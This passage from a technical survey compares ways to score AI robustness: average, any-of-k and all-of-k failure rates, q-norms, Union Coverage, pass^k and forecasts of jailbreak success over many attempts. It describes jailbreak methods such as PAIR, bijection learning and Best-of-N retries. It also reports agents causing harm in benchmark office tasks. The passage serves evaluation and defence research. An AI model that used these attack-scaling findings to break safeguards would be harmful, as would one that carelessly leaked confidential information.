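Fawzi and colleagues tested the relation on a linear classifier that told handwritten 4s from 5s. The smallest successful attack averaged 0.08 in length, while random noise could reach 0.97 before it changed the answer in more than 1% of draws, a ratio of about 12, as in the table. Their theorem for any linear classifier puts this ratio between about 9 and 19 for a 1% failure share at this image size. For two classifiers with curved boundaries in the same experiment, the ratios were about 11 and 10. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended the theory to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries don't curve too sharply.

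The changes that mislead a classifier can therefore be very close to an image and still be extremely rare among random changes. If a tester drew random changes at five times the attacker's distance from the image, it would take around 100 million draws to expect one failure. With 10,000 draws per image, the average failure rate and the any-of-10,000 rate would both almost certainly be zero. In practice, a large k doesn't bring a random test close to the worst case, and finding these changes takes a directed search.

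Supporters of the average see this rarity as a reason not to design a whole system around such inputs when nobody is looking for them. But the calculation covers only noise that changes each pixel independently. Fog and blur change many pixels together, so they can move an image much further towards the boundary than pixel noise of the same length. Showing that a classifier is safe in bad weather therefore requires a test with realistic corruptions, not just the √d result.

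### Tolerating a small share of failures

A plain average can hide a few very fragile images among many stable ones, and a worst-case score counts a one-in-a-billion failure the same as a common one. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a score between the two. The tester chooses a tolerance ρ and draws random changes to each image. An image passes if the classifier labels it correctly on at least a share 1 − ρ of the draws, and the score is the share of images that pass. With 100 draws and ρ = 1%, an image can be misclassified on one draw and still pass.

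The choice of ρ can matter a lot. With the rule applied to requests, model A, whose failures are spread evenly, passes for every request when ρ is 1% and for none when ρ is 0.5%. Model B passes for 99% of requests in both cases.

Robey and colleagues also trained classifiers to do well on this score. Worst-case training, in which the classifier practises on the most damaging change the developer can find, usually costs accuracy on ordinary images. Their method draws 20 random changes per image and concentrates on the ones with the largest errors. The table gives their results on small colour photographs, as percentages of images:

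| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under random noise | Correct under attack | Correct on at least 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Worst-case | 84.4 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Tolerant (ρ method) | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

The tolerant method kept almost all of the ordinary accuracy and scored best in the last column. But its accuracy under attack was only 0.7%, so it suits only uses in which nobody searches for failures.

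The geometry of random noise explains why tolerating some failures can reduce accuracy so little. A linear classifier that has to withstand every change up to length ε must keep each image at least ε away from the boundary. If it may fail on a share ρ of random changes, a distance of about ε · z/√d is enough, where d is the number of dimensions and z is 2.33 for ρ = 1%. With 784 dimensions, that is about a twelfth of ε. For a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, Robey and colleagues prove that the extra error caused by the robustness requirement shrinks towards zero as d grows for any ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0. They also construct problems in which a tolerant classifier needs no more training examples than an ordinary one, while a worst-case classifier needs many more.

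They also claim that the tolerant method needs considerably less computing time to train than worst-case training, but Zhang and colleagues found that it needs more. In their tests, it took 61 seconds per pass through the training images, against 30 for standard worst-case training and 3 for ordinary training. Each random change is quick to draw, but the method draws many for each image.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the gain in robustness. In their comparison, worst-case training generally did better under random noise than methods designed for random noise, and they tentatively suggest that developers may have little practical need for the special methods. Much of this disagreement comes from what the two groups count. Robey and colleagues score all images, so one that the classifier gets wrong without any noise normally counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues leave those images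 out, on the grounds that robustness has no meaning for an answer that was wrong to begin with. Multiplying their score by the accuracy without noise gives a rough figure for all images:

| Training | Correct without noise | Of those, correct on at least 99% of draws | Rough share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85% |
| With simple random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89% |
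| Tolerant (ρ method) | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83% |
| Worst-case | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82% |

Worst-case training ranks first in the third column and last in the fourth. An operator who wants to know how many wrong answers to expect needs the fourth, because users will also encounter errors on clean images. Training with simple random noise did best in that column and took about as much computation as ordinary training. The tolerant method did worse here than in the original study, which reported 88.6%. When the noise was nearly four times as strong, worst-case training did best on both measures. It was right on about 80% of noisy images overall, compared with about 66% for training with simple random noise and 45% for ordinary training.

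### Choosing the distribution

All these figures depend on the choice of distribution, so an average failure rate on noisy images means little without a description of the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested the same ordinary classifier with three kinds of pixel noise at the same maximum strength. Its average failure rate was 53% with uniform noise, which makes every permitted change to a pixel equally likely, but 69% and 70% with two bell-shaped distributions.

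The models' ranking varied less than their failure rates. Under all three kinds of noise, worst-case training did best, followed by training with uniform noise and then ordinary training. But the order can reverse over a wider range of changes. Liu and colleagues measured how far a model's internal description of an image spreads out as the image changes, where lower values mean more stability. DINO v2 was more stable than a CLIP model of the same size under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084), but CLIP was more stable under defocus blur (0.108 against 0.146). Which model looks better on average therefore depends on how much blur the tester includes.

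Defenders of the average can reply that an any-of-k rate also depends on choices, including the goals, the attack and k. They can add that data, such as records of how often a camera operates in fog, can settle the choice of distribution but not how hard an imagined attacker will try. Suppose a classifier fails on 2% of images in clear weather, 10% in rain and 40% in fog (invented figures). Weighting the three conditions equally gives an average of about 17%. In a place with 90% clear weather, 8% rain and 2% fog, the expected failure rate is 3.4%. If a tester publishes the three rates separately, every operator can do this calculation with local weather records.

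This reply works only if someone has collected the records. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in terms of real-world frequencies, but their score weights the 15 corruption types equally. The score is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't predict how often a classifier will fail on images from any particular camera.

Another objection is that a developer can lower an average by adding easy tests. If a model fails on half of its inputs under one attack, adding four attacks that never work lowers the average from 50% to 10%, while a score that counts an input as a failure if any attack succeeds stays at 50%. Liu and colleagues formally require that a model never look more robust because the tester allowed more kinds of change. Their own measures depend on the extremes and so meet this requirement, which an average generally does not.

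Whether the fall from 50% to 10% is misleading depends on what the list represents. If a tester adds sunny days to a test that had covered only storms, the expected failure rate should fall, because the camera will also be used on sunny days. A list of attacks usually isn't based on how often each attack occurs. Counting each attack equally assumes that an attacker picks one at random, so the objection holds for averages over attacks. A benchmark with a fixed list that every developer has to use, such as ImageNet-C, at least prevents anyone from padding the test to improve a score.

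The most serious limit of the average failure rate is that an opponent who searches for failures doesn't sample from the tester's distribution. Improving the average can even make a network easier to attack. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed how strongly individual units in a network specialise in particular classes of image. Reducing this specialisation raised one network's accuracy across all corruption types and strengths from 13.5% to 17%. But less specialised networks were also easier to fool with gradient-based attacks, which a developer measuring only the average would have missed.

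Han and colleagues argue that the average still carries some information about attacks, because a misleading input is easier to find when a larger share of the nearby inputs mislead the model. They add that the ease of finding one also depends on the search method. With the linear classifier, an attacker who knows the weights succeeds at distance D, while random noise five times as long almost never does. The argument holds better for attackers who guess, as in the Best-of-N attack by Hughes and colleagues, where the attacker tries randomly sampled changes to a request. The average failure rate on that request, measured with the same random changes, is the attacker's chance of success on each attempt.

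## The case for reporting the whole curve

For a single request, the average failure rate fixes the any-of-k rate at every budget, provided that attempts are independent. For a whole test it doesn't, because p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies between goals. With E as the mean over goals, the three scores are

average failure rate = E[p]

any-of-k rate = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

all-of-k rate = E[p^k]

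No single figure shows how p varies, so some researchers want testers to publish results for several budgets or settings and let readers pick the figure they need. On this view, the average is the first point on the any-of-k curve, and a tester who has recorded the whole curve has no reason to publish only one point.

A reader can also calculate the all-of-k rate from the curve. For two attempts, it is twice the average rate minus the any-of-2 rate. For larger k, the calculation uses the any-of rates at every budget up to k.

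Reporting results at a single budget can also mislead readers about how methods rank, because two curves can cross. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. They recommend giving every method the same budget and reporting how failures accumulate. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) made an early version of this argument for image classifiers. It proposed plotting robustness against the permitted size of the change to an image, instead of reporting robustness at one size.

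### A scale from the mean to the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, treat the average and the worst case as two ends of one scale. The tester draws random changes to an image, measures the loss L (how wrong the classifier's answer is) for each, and calculates the q-norm:

( E[L^q] )^(1/q)

At q = 1 the norm is the ordinary mean. As q increases, the largest losses dominate and the norm approaches the maximum. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the norm is 3 at q = 1, about 4.6 at q = 2 and about 7.8 at q = 10. The tester then averages the norms over images.

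Rice and colleagues suspect that most people want something between the two ends. Their results for small colour photographs show how much the choice of q matters (lower losses are better):

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
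| Worst-case | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The classifier with worst-case training comes last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first from q = 100 onwards. A reader who saw only the first and last columns would know that the order reverses, but not at which q.

The q-norm looks a lot like the any-of-k rate when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In that case it equals p^(1/q). With p = 1% and q = 10 the norm is 63%, almost exactly the any-of-100 rate. Both measures start at the average and climb towards 100% for any p above zero. But the match at 63% is a coincidence of the chosen p:

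| Chance of failure per attempt | q-norm, q = 10 | Any-of-100 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 25% | 0.01% |

The q-norm penalizes very rare failures much more heavily than the any-of-k rate does. An any-of-100 rate of 0.01% means that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, but the q-norm of 25% in the same row isn't the success probability of any particular attack. Robey and colleagues make the related complaint that q is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to a classifier's robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this complaint.

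With graded losses, the q-norm has the advantage that it can give a detailed harmful answer more weight than a vague one. An any-of-k rate needs a yes-or-no verdict on each attempt, so it counts the two answers the same unless the tester moves the threshold. Rice and colleagues claim that the norm reaches the worst case only for smooth losses. With a yes-or-no loss, the failing inputs can be so rare that a random draw has zero probability of hitting one. The norm is then zero at every q, even though an attacker might find a failure.

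Large values of q are also hard to measure. For the classifier with ordinary training, 500 random draws gave an estimate of 1.216 at q = 1,000. A method that moved gradually towards high-loss changes gave 4.991 with the same number of steps, still far below the loss under attack.

### Attacks with many settings

The attempts on a curve can also be different versions of one attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that jailbreak papers often publish the success rate for one or a few settings, and that later papers treat this figure as representative. They propose two additions. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the mean of all the settings tested:

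VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

It is 0 when every setting succeeds equally often and close to 1 when only one succeeds. Union Coverage is the share of harmful requests on which at least one setting succeeds, so it is an any-of-k rate with the k settings as the attempts.

The study tested two attacks on small open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. In PAIR, a second AI model rewrites the request over several rounds, and the study varied that model's instructions and the number of rounds. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a letter code and sends the request in that code. The study varied the code and the number of teaching examples.

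| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

A developer who saw only the 17% in the last row might think that Llama-3.1-8B resists the attack, even though for 43 of the 100 requests, at least one setting worked. Maple and colleagues use the same gap to answer the objection that only an attacker's best case matters, since an attacker who switches settings can do better than the best single setting. Readers usually can't calculate Union Coverage from published papers, because a list of success rates doesn't show which requests each setting broke.

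Union Coverage is the more useful of the two measures. VSM, like any average over a list of attacks, depends on which attacks the tester includes. In six of the 36 bijection settings, every letter stands for itself, so the request isn't encoded. On Mistral-7B, these six had a mean success rate of 66%, while most of the others were near zero. If the list contains only those six, VSM falls from 0.803 to about 0.19, but Union Coverage barely changes, at 95%.

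Union Coverage has a different problem. Trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, and some requests might have succeeded after 36 attempts with the best setting alone. Maple and colleagues ran each setting once per request, so their design can't separate the benefit of variety from that of repetition.

### When every attempt has to succeed

An AI agent that handles a customer's refund correctly only once in k attempts is little use to a company. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure for such uses called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It is an all-of-k rate in which success means doing useful work. They gave agents simulated customers, a company database and a set of rules, and checked the database after each conversation. An agent running GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt,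 but only about 25% on all eight attempts.

If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the all-of-8 rate would be about 2%. The actual rate was 25%, which means the agent was dependable on some tasks and much weaker on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends using such gaps as a diagnostic, since a large gap shows that repeated attempts share some source of variation.

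Yao and colleagues estimate the measure by counting selections, as Chen and colleagues did for pass@k. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate for the task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With six successes in eight attempts and k = 4, this gives 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful run to be drawn more than once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) says that testers should calculate the figure for each task before averaging, as with the any-of-k rate. The estimate also assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says this holds only if earlier attempts leave no changes in the systems the agent uses.

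Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, publish the average, any-of-k and all-of-k rates together. They gave eleven models 45 accounting tasks, with eight runs at each, and counted a run as a success only if it met every criterion. Four of the models show how much an average leaves out:

| Model | Average success | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% |
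| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest average of the eleven models, but it matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the all-of-8 measure. Kimi K3, with almost the same average as Gemini, produced a fully correct result on more tasks than Gemini but did not succeed on all eight attempts at any task. An auditor who can check several drafts and keep a good one would get more from Kimi K3. With Gemini, the auditor could at least identify a group of tasks that Gemini reliably gets right.

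In attack tests, an all-of-k rate shows the share of goals an attacker can achieve dependably. Suppose model C fails 10% of the time on every harmful request, while model D always fails on 15% of requests and never fails on the rest.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 15% |
| Any-of-10 rate | 65% | 15% |
| All-of-10 rate | practically 0% | 15% |

Model C looks safer on the average and all-of-10 rates, but model D looks safer on the any-of-10 rate. Someone who needs only one answer would do better against C, while someone building a product that needs the jailbreak to work every time would choose D.

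A similar reversal occurs in real agents. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five attempts at each of 110 ordinary office tasks in which a careless action would cause harm, such as putting the reason for a confidential meeting in a shared calendar. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided harm on all five attempts for 23.6% of tasks, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek avoided harm on at least one attempt for 51.8% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for Gemini.

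These two figures still don't determine the average. Gemini caused harm at least once on 76.4% of tasks and every time on 53.6%. Its average failure rate could be from about 58% to 72%, depending on how often it failed on the tasks where it caused harm in some runs but not all. The range for DeepSeek is about 57% to 82%, so a reader can't tell which model caused harm more often overall. Li and colleagues note that their results measure consistency rather than the likelihood of an unsafe action.

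The names pass@k and pass^k can be confusing in safety tests, since a "pass" may be either a safe attempt or a successful attack. In BARC-Bench a pass is a safe attempt, so pass^5 is 100% minus the any-of-5 failure rate. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) instead counts a successful attack as a pass, so its pass@k is the any-of-k failure rate. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), another security test for agents, reports the share of attempts on which an attack succeeds and adds pass^k to show how reliable the agent is over repeated trials.

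An all-of-k rate can also measure the judge instead of the model. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak prompt as successful only if an AI judge returned a harmful verdict k times in a row. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. It therefore shows that many cases were borderline for the judge, not how often the jailbreaks would fail against the target model.

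In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency without choosing a k. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate, and then average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure separates predictable failures from random ones well when failures are common but poorly when they are rare. For example, the imaginary models A and B, which both fail 1% of the time on average, score 0.96 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities could hide an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time.

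### Attempts to first success

An any-of-k curve also shows how many attempts an attacker needs. Its height at k is the share of goals on which the first success comes by attempt k. If each attempt at a goal has an independent 1% chance of success, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, but half of attackers succeed by the 69th.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, calculate the figure from stored results. If s of M attempts at a goal succeeded, and the order of attempts is random, the first success comes on average at position

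(M + 1) / (s + 1)

If one of 100 attempts succeeds, the expected number of attempts to first success is about 50; if four succeed, it is about 20. This measure can distinguish attacks that have similar any-of-k rates. In one comparison on two undefended models, two attacks each broke between 89% and 96% of goals within 100 attempts, but the median number of attempts to first success was below 2 for one attack and above 11 for the other.

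The whole curve also helps to explain one of their results for defences. On the model Gemma-2-9B, a defence that asks the model to assess each request before answering stopped 99.8% of attempts but lost 12 of 100 goals within 100 attempts each. A separate classifier that screened requests stopped only 95.6% of attempts but lost 10 goals. Roughly 20 of 10,000 attempts succeeded against the first defence, spread over 12 goals, compared with about 440 against the classifier, concentrated on 10. An attacker would typically need dozens of attempts to break a vulnerable goal under the first defence, and far fewer under the classifier. The any-of-100 rates are too close to show this difference, and the average failure rates make the first defence look about 20 times safer, although it lost slightly more goals.

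Goals that never break have no first success, and leaving them out can distort the median. If an attacker breaks four goals after 2, 3, 40 and 60 attempts, the median is 21.5. If a developer then fully protects the last two goals, the median drops to 2.5, and the improved model appears easier to break. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) avoids this by borrowing from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last. It records an unbroken goal as lasting beyond the end of the test, plots the share broken at each step, and uses the area under that curve as a single score. Protecting the last two goals would reduce the area, so the score would reflect the improvement. But very different curves can have similar areas. Over 100 steps, breaking 10% of goals immediately gives about the same area as breaking 20% halfway through.

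An attack's first success on a goal often comes early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attack that refined its prompts in steps succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. The study concludes that further refinement brings diminishing returns. But most successes would still come early even if refinement helped somewhat, because the attack achieves the easiest goals first and only the harder ones remain for later steps.

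### The costs of reporting more

Repeated runs cost money. Huang and colleagues needed 3,960 runs for eleven models, which would cost about $7,500 at their average prices, compared with about $930 for one run per task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business agents, ran 507 tasks 20 times each, or 10,140 runs per model.

Most of this extra work is needed only if the tester would otherwise have made a single attempt. A tester who has already made 100 attempts per goal can calculate the rate at every smaller budget without making more. Maple and colleagues make the same point about settings, since researchers often try several before choosing one to publish and so already have the other results. Less of the work is already done in tests that stop at the first success, such as the Best-of-N experiment by Hughes and colleagues. Stopping early gives the any-of-k curve with fewer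 attempts, but the tester has to continue after a success to measure the all-of-k rate.

A curve also needs attempts that differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues discovered that the 100 attempts at each goal in one of their early experiments were nearly identical, because neither the prompt nor the model's settings introduced any variation. They now recommend checking what share of the answers are distinct. Even with good data, eight runs give no direct evidence about the ninth, so estimating the curve beyond eight requires a method for extrapolating it.

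A full curve is hard to summarize in a headline, and it gives anyone with an interest in the result more figures to choose from. Using the accounting results, Kimi K3's developer could truthfully advertise that the model completes 58% of tasks within eight tries, and a competitor could truthfully reply that it reliably completes none. Some AI developers already publish attack success rates at more than one budget, so journalists and customers have to decide which to repeat. Developers could reduce the problem by naming the headline figure and its budget before running the test. Still, selective quotation is easier to catch when the developer has published all the figures.

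A short table can hold most of this information. If the tester lists how many goals had no failures in n attempts, how many had one, and so on up to n, a reader can calculate the average failure rate and estimate the any-of-k and all-of-k rates for every k up to n. For the invented test of five goals with four attempts each, the table would show two goals with no failures, two with one and one with four. Attackers can't learn from the table which requests work. Readers can't use it to calculate Union Coverage, which requires knowing which goals each setting broke, but the tester can also report those goals by number without naming them.

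## Whether an average predicts failure under many attempts

An attacker may make many more attempts than is practical for a tester. Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts per request, which is too many for a routine test. Most testers would rather make 10 or 100 attempts per goal, or even one, and calculate the failure rate for larger numbers of attempts.

Several groups have tried to predict failure under many attempts for attacks that retry at random. The average failure rate alone predicts very little. Success counts for each goal are much better predictors, and can often predict the failure rate at ten times the tested budget to within a few percentage points. Researchers still disagree about what happens beyond that budget.

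### Why the average predicts too many failures

The simplest way to forecast the any-of-k rate is to put the average failure rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. The result is too high for any k above 1 if goals differ in difficulty, as in the invented test of five goals. Suppose a test has two goals, and each attempt at either one has a 9% chance of success. The any-of-10 rate is 61%. If the chance is instead 0% on one goal and 18% on the other, the average is still 9%, but the any-of-10 rate is 0% on the first goal and 86% on the second, or 43% overall.

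The same thing happens with any set of unequal goals, because each extra point of p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)^k than the one before. This is a case of Jensen's inequality:

E[1 − (1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^k

For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if every goal has the same p.

The error can be large in real tests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues ran one attack 100 times on each of 100 goals against three small models whose defence was to assess each request before answering.

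| Model | Average failure rate | Simple formula, k = 100 | Measured any-of-100 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.69% | 99% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.77% | 83% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22% | 20% | 15% |

The formula overshoots by 61 points for Qwen and by 5 for Gemma, so a tester can't repair it with a fixed correction. Qwen's average failure rate is eight times Gemma's, but its any-of-100 rate is only about one and a half times as high.

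### A curve for goals of varying difficulty

A better forecast needs some description of how p varies between goals. Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and the density at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

The average of p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches 0, which means that many goals are very hard.

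The any-of-k rate follows in a few steps. A goal with success probability p survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over all goals gives the unbroken share, the share of goals that the attacker has not achieved after k attempts:

unbroken share = ∫ (1 − p)^k · p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β)

Here p runs from 0 to 1, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two powers of 1 − p combine into (1 − p)^(β+k−1), so the integral is the same as the one that defines B(α, β), except that β + k replaces β. The result is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), which can also be written as a product of k fractions:

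unbroken share = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that a goal that has survived so far also survives the next attempt. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations, the first attempt succeeds on 0.4/4.4 of goals, or about 9%. On goals that have already survived 100 attempts, the next attempt succeeds only 0.4/104.4 of the time, or about 0.4%. The rate falls because the easy goals have dropped out, not because any goal has become harder.

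Each fraction is close to 1 − α/j once the number of attempts j is large. Multiplying many of these together gives a power law:

unbroken share ≈ C · k^(−α)

The constant C is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example C is about 1.69. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, so it falls from 26% at 100 attempts to 11% at 1,000 and 4% at 10,000. A larger α makes the attacker's progress faster. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage about attack budgets, but their formulas agree with this.)

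The table compares this example with three other sets of goals that have the same average.

| How p varies between goals | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Slightly (α = 4, β = 40) | 9% | 58% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Widely (α = 0.4, β = 4) | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| Extremely (α = 0.04, β = 0.4) | 9% | 17% | 25% | 31% |

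A tester who knows only the 9% has no way to choose between the rows. The simple formula always gives the first row.

### The hardest goals shape the curve

For a single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts all fail 37% of the time, and 1,000 attempts all fail only 0.004% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues explain how these exponential curves for single goals can add up to a power law for the whole test.

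After k attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all the goals with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of goals with p below 1/k. As k grows, the remaining goals get harder, and the curve depends on how many such goals the test contains. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the curve follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The Beta distribution has this shape, with b = α, as do several other families. For the repeated-jailbreak data, they preferred a relative of the Beta distribution with an adjustable upper limit, because the highest success rate in a data set was often only about 1% or 10%.

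Their theory also offers a reason why one model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the pattern. The model failed on every request within the budget that Hughes and colleagues allowed, and the share of requests it had not yet failed on fell faster than any power law. The theory predicts this when, as here, the attack success rates have no long tail of extremely hard requests.

The average failure rate contains almost no information about this tail. For example, if 10 of 100 goals have a success probability of 90% per attempt and the other 90 have one of 0.1%, the average is 9.1% and the any-of-1,000 rate is 67%. If a developer lowers the success probability of the 90 hard goals to 0.01%, the average falls only to 9.0%, but the any-of-1,000 rate falls to 19%. The hard goals produce nearly all of the later rise in the curve but contribute very little to the average.

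### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER. They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two AI judges. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure the any-of-1,000 rate accurately. They then tried to predict that rate from a random sample of 100 of those attempts per request.

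SABER first finds the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as evidence that p is small, not that p is zero. The version that usually worked best, the anchored estimator, then starts from the measured rate at n attempts and uses the model only to extend it to N:

unbroken share at N ≈ unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α

If 26% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 is 26% × 0.4, or about 10.5%. Anchoring removes the need for β and partly corrects for the mismatch between the Beta curve and the real goals.

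The method they compared it with applies the simple formula to each request's observed success rate. This shortcut, which Chen and colleagues showed to be too low on average, errs in the opposite direction from using the overall average. Any request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so the forecast never lets it break. One combination, a trained attack on GPT-4.1-mini, shows the two errors side by side:

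| Method | Any-of-1,000 rate |
|---|---|
| Simple formula with the overall average (about 27%) | practically 100% |
| Simple formula with each request's observed rate | 63.4% |
| SABER | 74.3% |
| Measured | 75.2% |

SABER was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points over the 12 combinations, and the comparison method by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the individual results.

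SABER did well, but the method it was compared with is weak. The measured rate was above 99% in three of the 12 combinations, which leaves little room for SABER to be wrong. Its worst miss was about six points (82.5% against 88.6%), and its predictions were too low in nine combinations. Underestimating the rate is the more dangerous error in a safety test, and Feng and colleagues list this bias as a problem for future work. The Beta assumption clearly passed their own checks in nine combinations. In the other three, an unusual number of requests seemed either almost impossible or almost certain to break, and the fitted curve did not capture this two-peaked pattern well.

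The method can also predict how many attempts are needed to reach a target rate. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack on Llama-3.1-8B would need 466 attempts per request to break 95% of requests. The true number was 484. Two other predictions were 382, when the true number was 320, and 197, when it was 223.

Testers who can make only a limited number of attempts may do better to try more goals than to repeat each goal more often. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 goals. But lists of harmful requests are often much shorter than that, and once testers have tried every request, they have to use their remaining attempts on repeats.

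Researchers in code generation face the same problem with pass@k and have reached similar solutions. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) also pools information across tasks, so that the estimate for a task with few or no successes draws on results from the others. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard forecasts have statistical flaws and proposes adjusting the number of samples per problem during the test instead of fixing it in advance.

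### When one attack overtakes another

The Beta model also explains how the ranking of two attacks can depend on k alone. In the reversal that Feng and colleagues found on GPT-4.1-mini, the early leader used a trained model to write an addition to the request, and the attack that overtook it within 15 attempts made random changes to the text. These are the fitted parameters, the averages they imply and the measured rates at 1,000 attempts:

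| Attack | α | β | Implied average | Any-of-1,000 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75% |
| Random changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 93% |

The trained attack worked nearly every time on some requests and almost never on others, so once it had broken the first group, further attempts broke few others. The random attack had a modest chance on many more requests, so it kept breaking new ones.

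For the same reason, the ranking of two defences or two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows. No forecast based only on the averages can show this, because the simple formula preserves the order of the averages at any number of attempts.

### Evidence that the exponent drifts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. He borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of varying depth. To produce a harmful answer, the target model has to get over two barriers. One belongs to the request, and the other depends on the particular altered version of the request that the attacker sends. The chance that an answer is harmful is

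p = exp(−A − H/T)

A is the request's own barrier, H is the barrier for the altered version, and T is the temperature setting. The value of p is capped at 1. H follows an exponential distribution, so low barriers are more common than high ones, and its scale differs between requests. Five numbers describe how A and the scale of H vary across requests.

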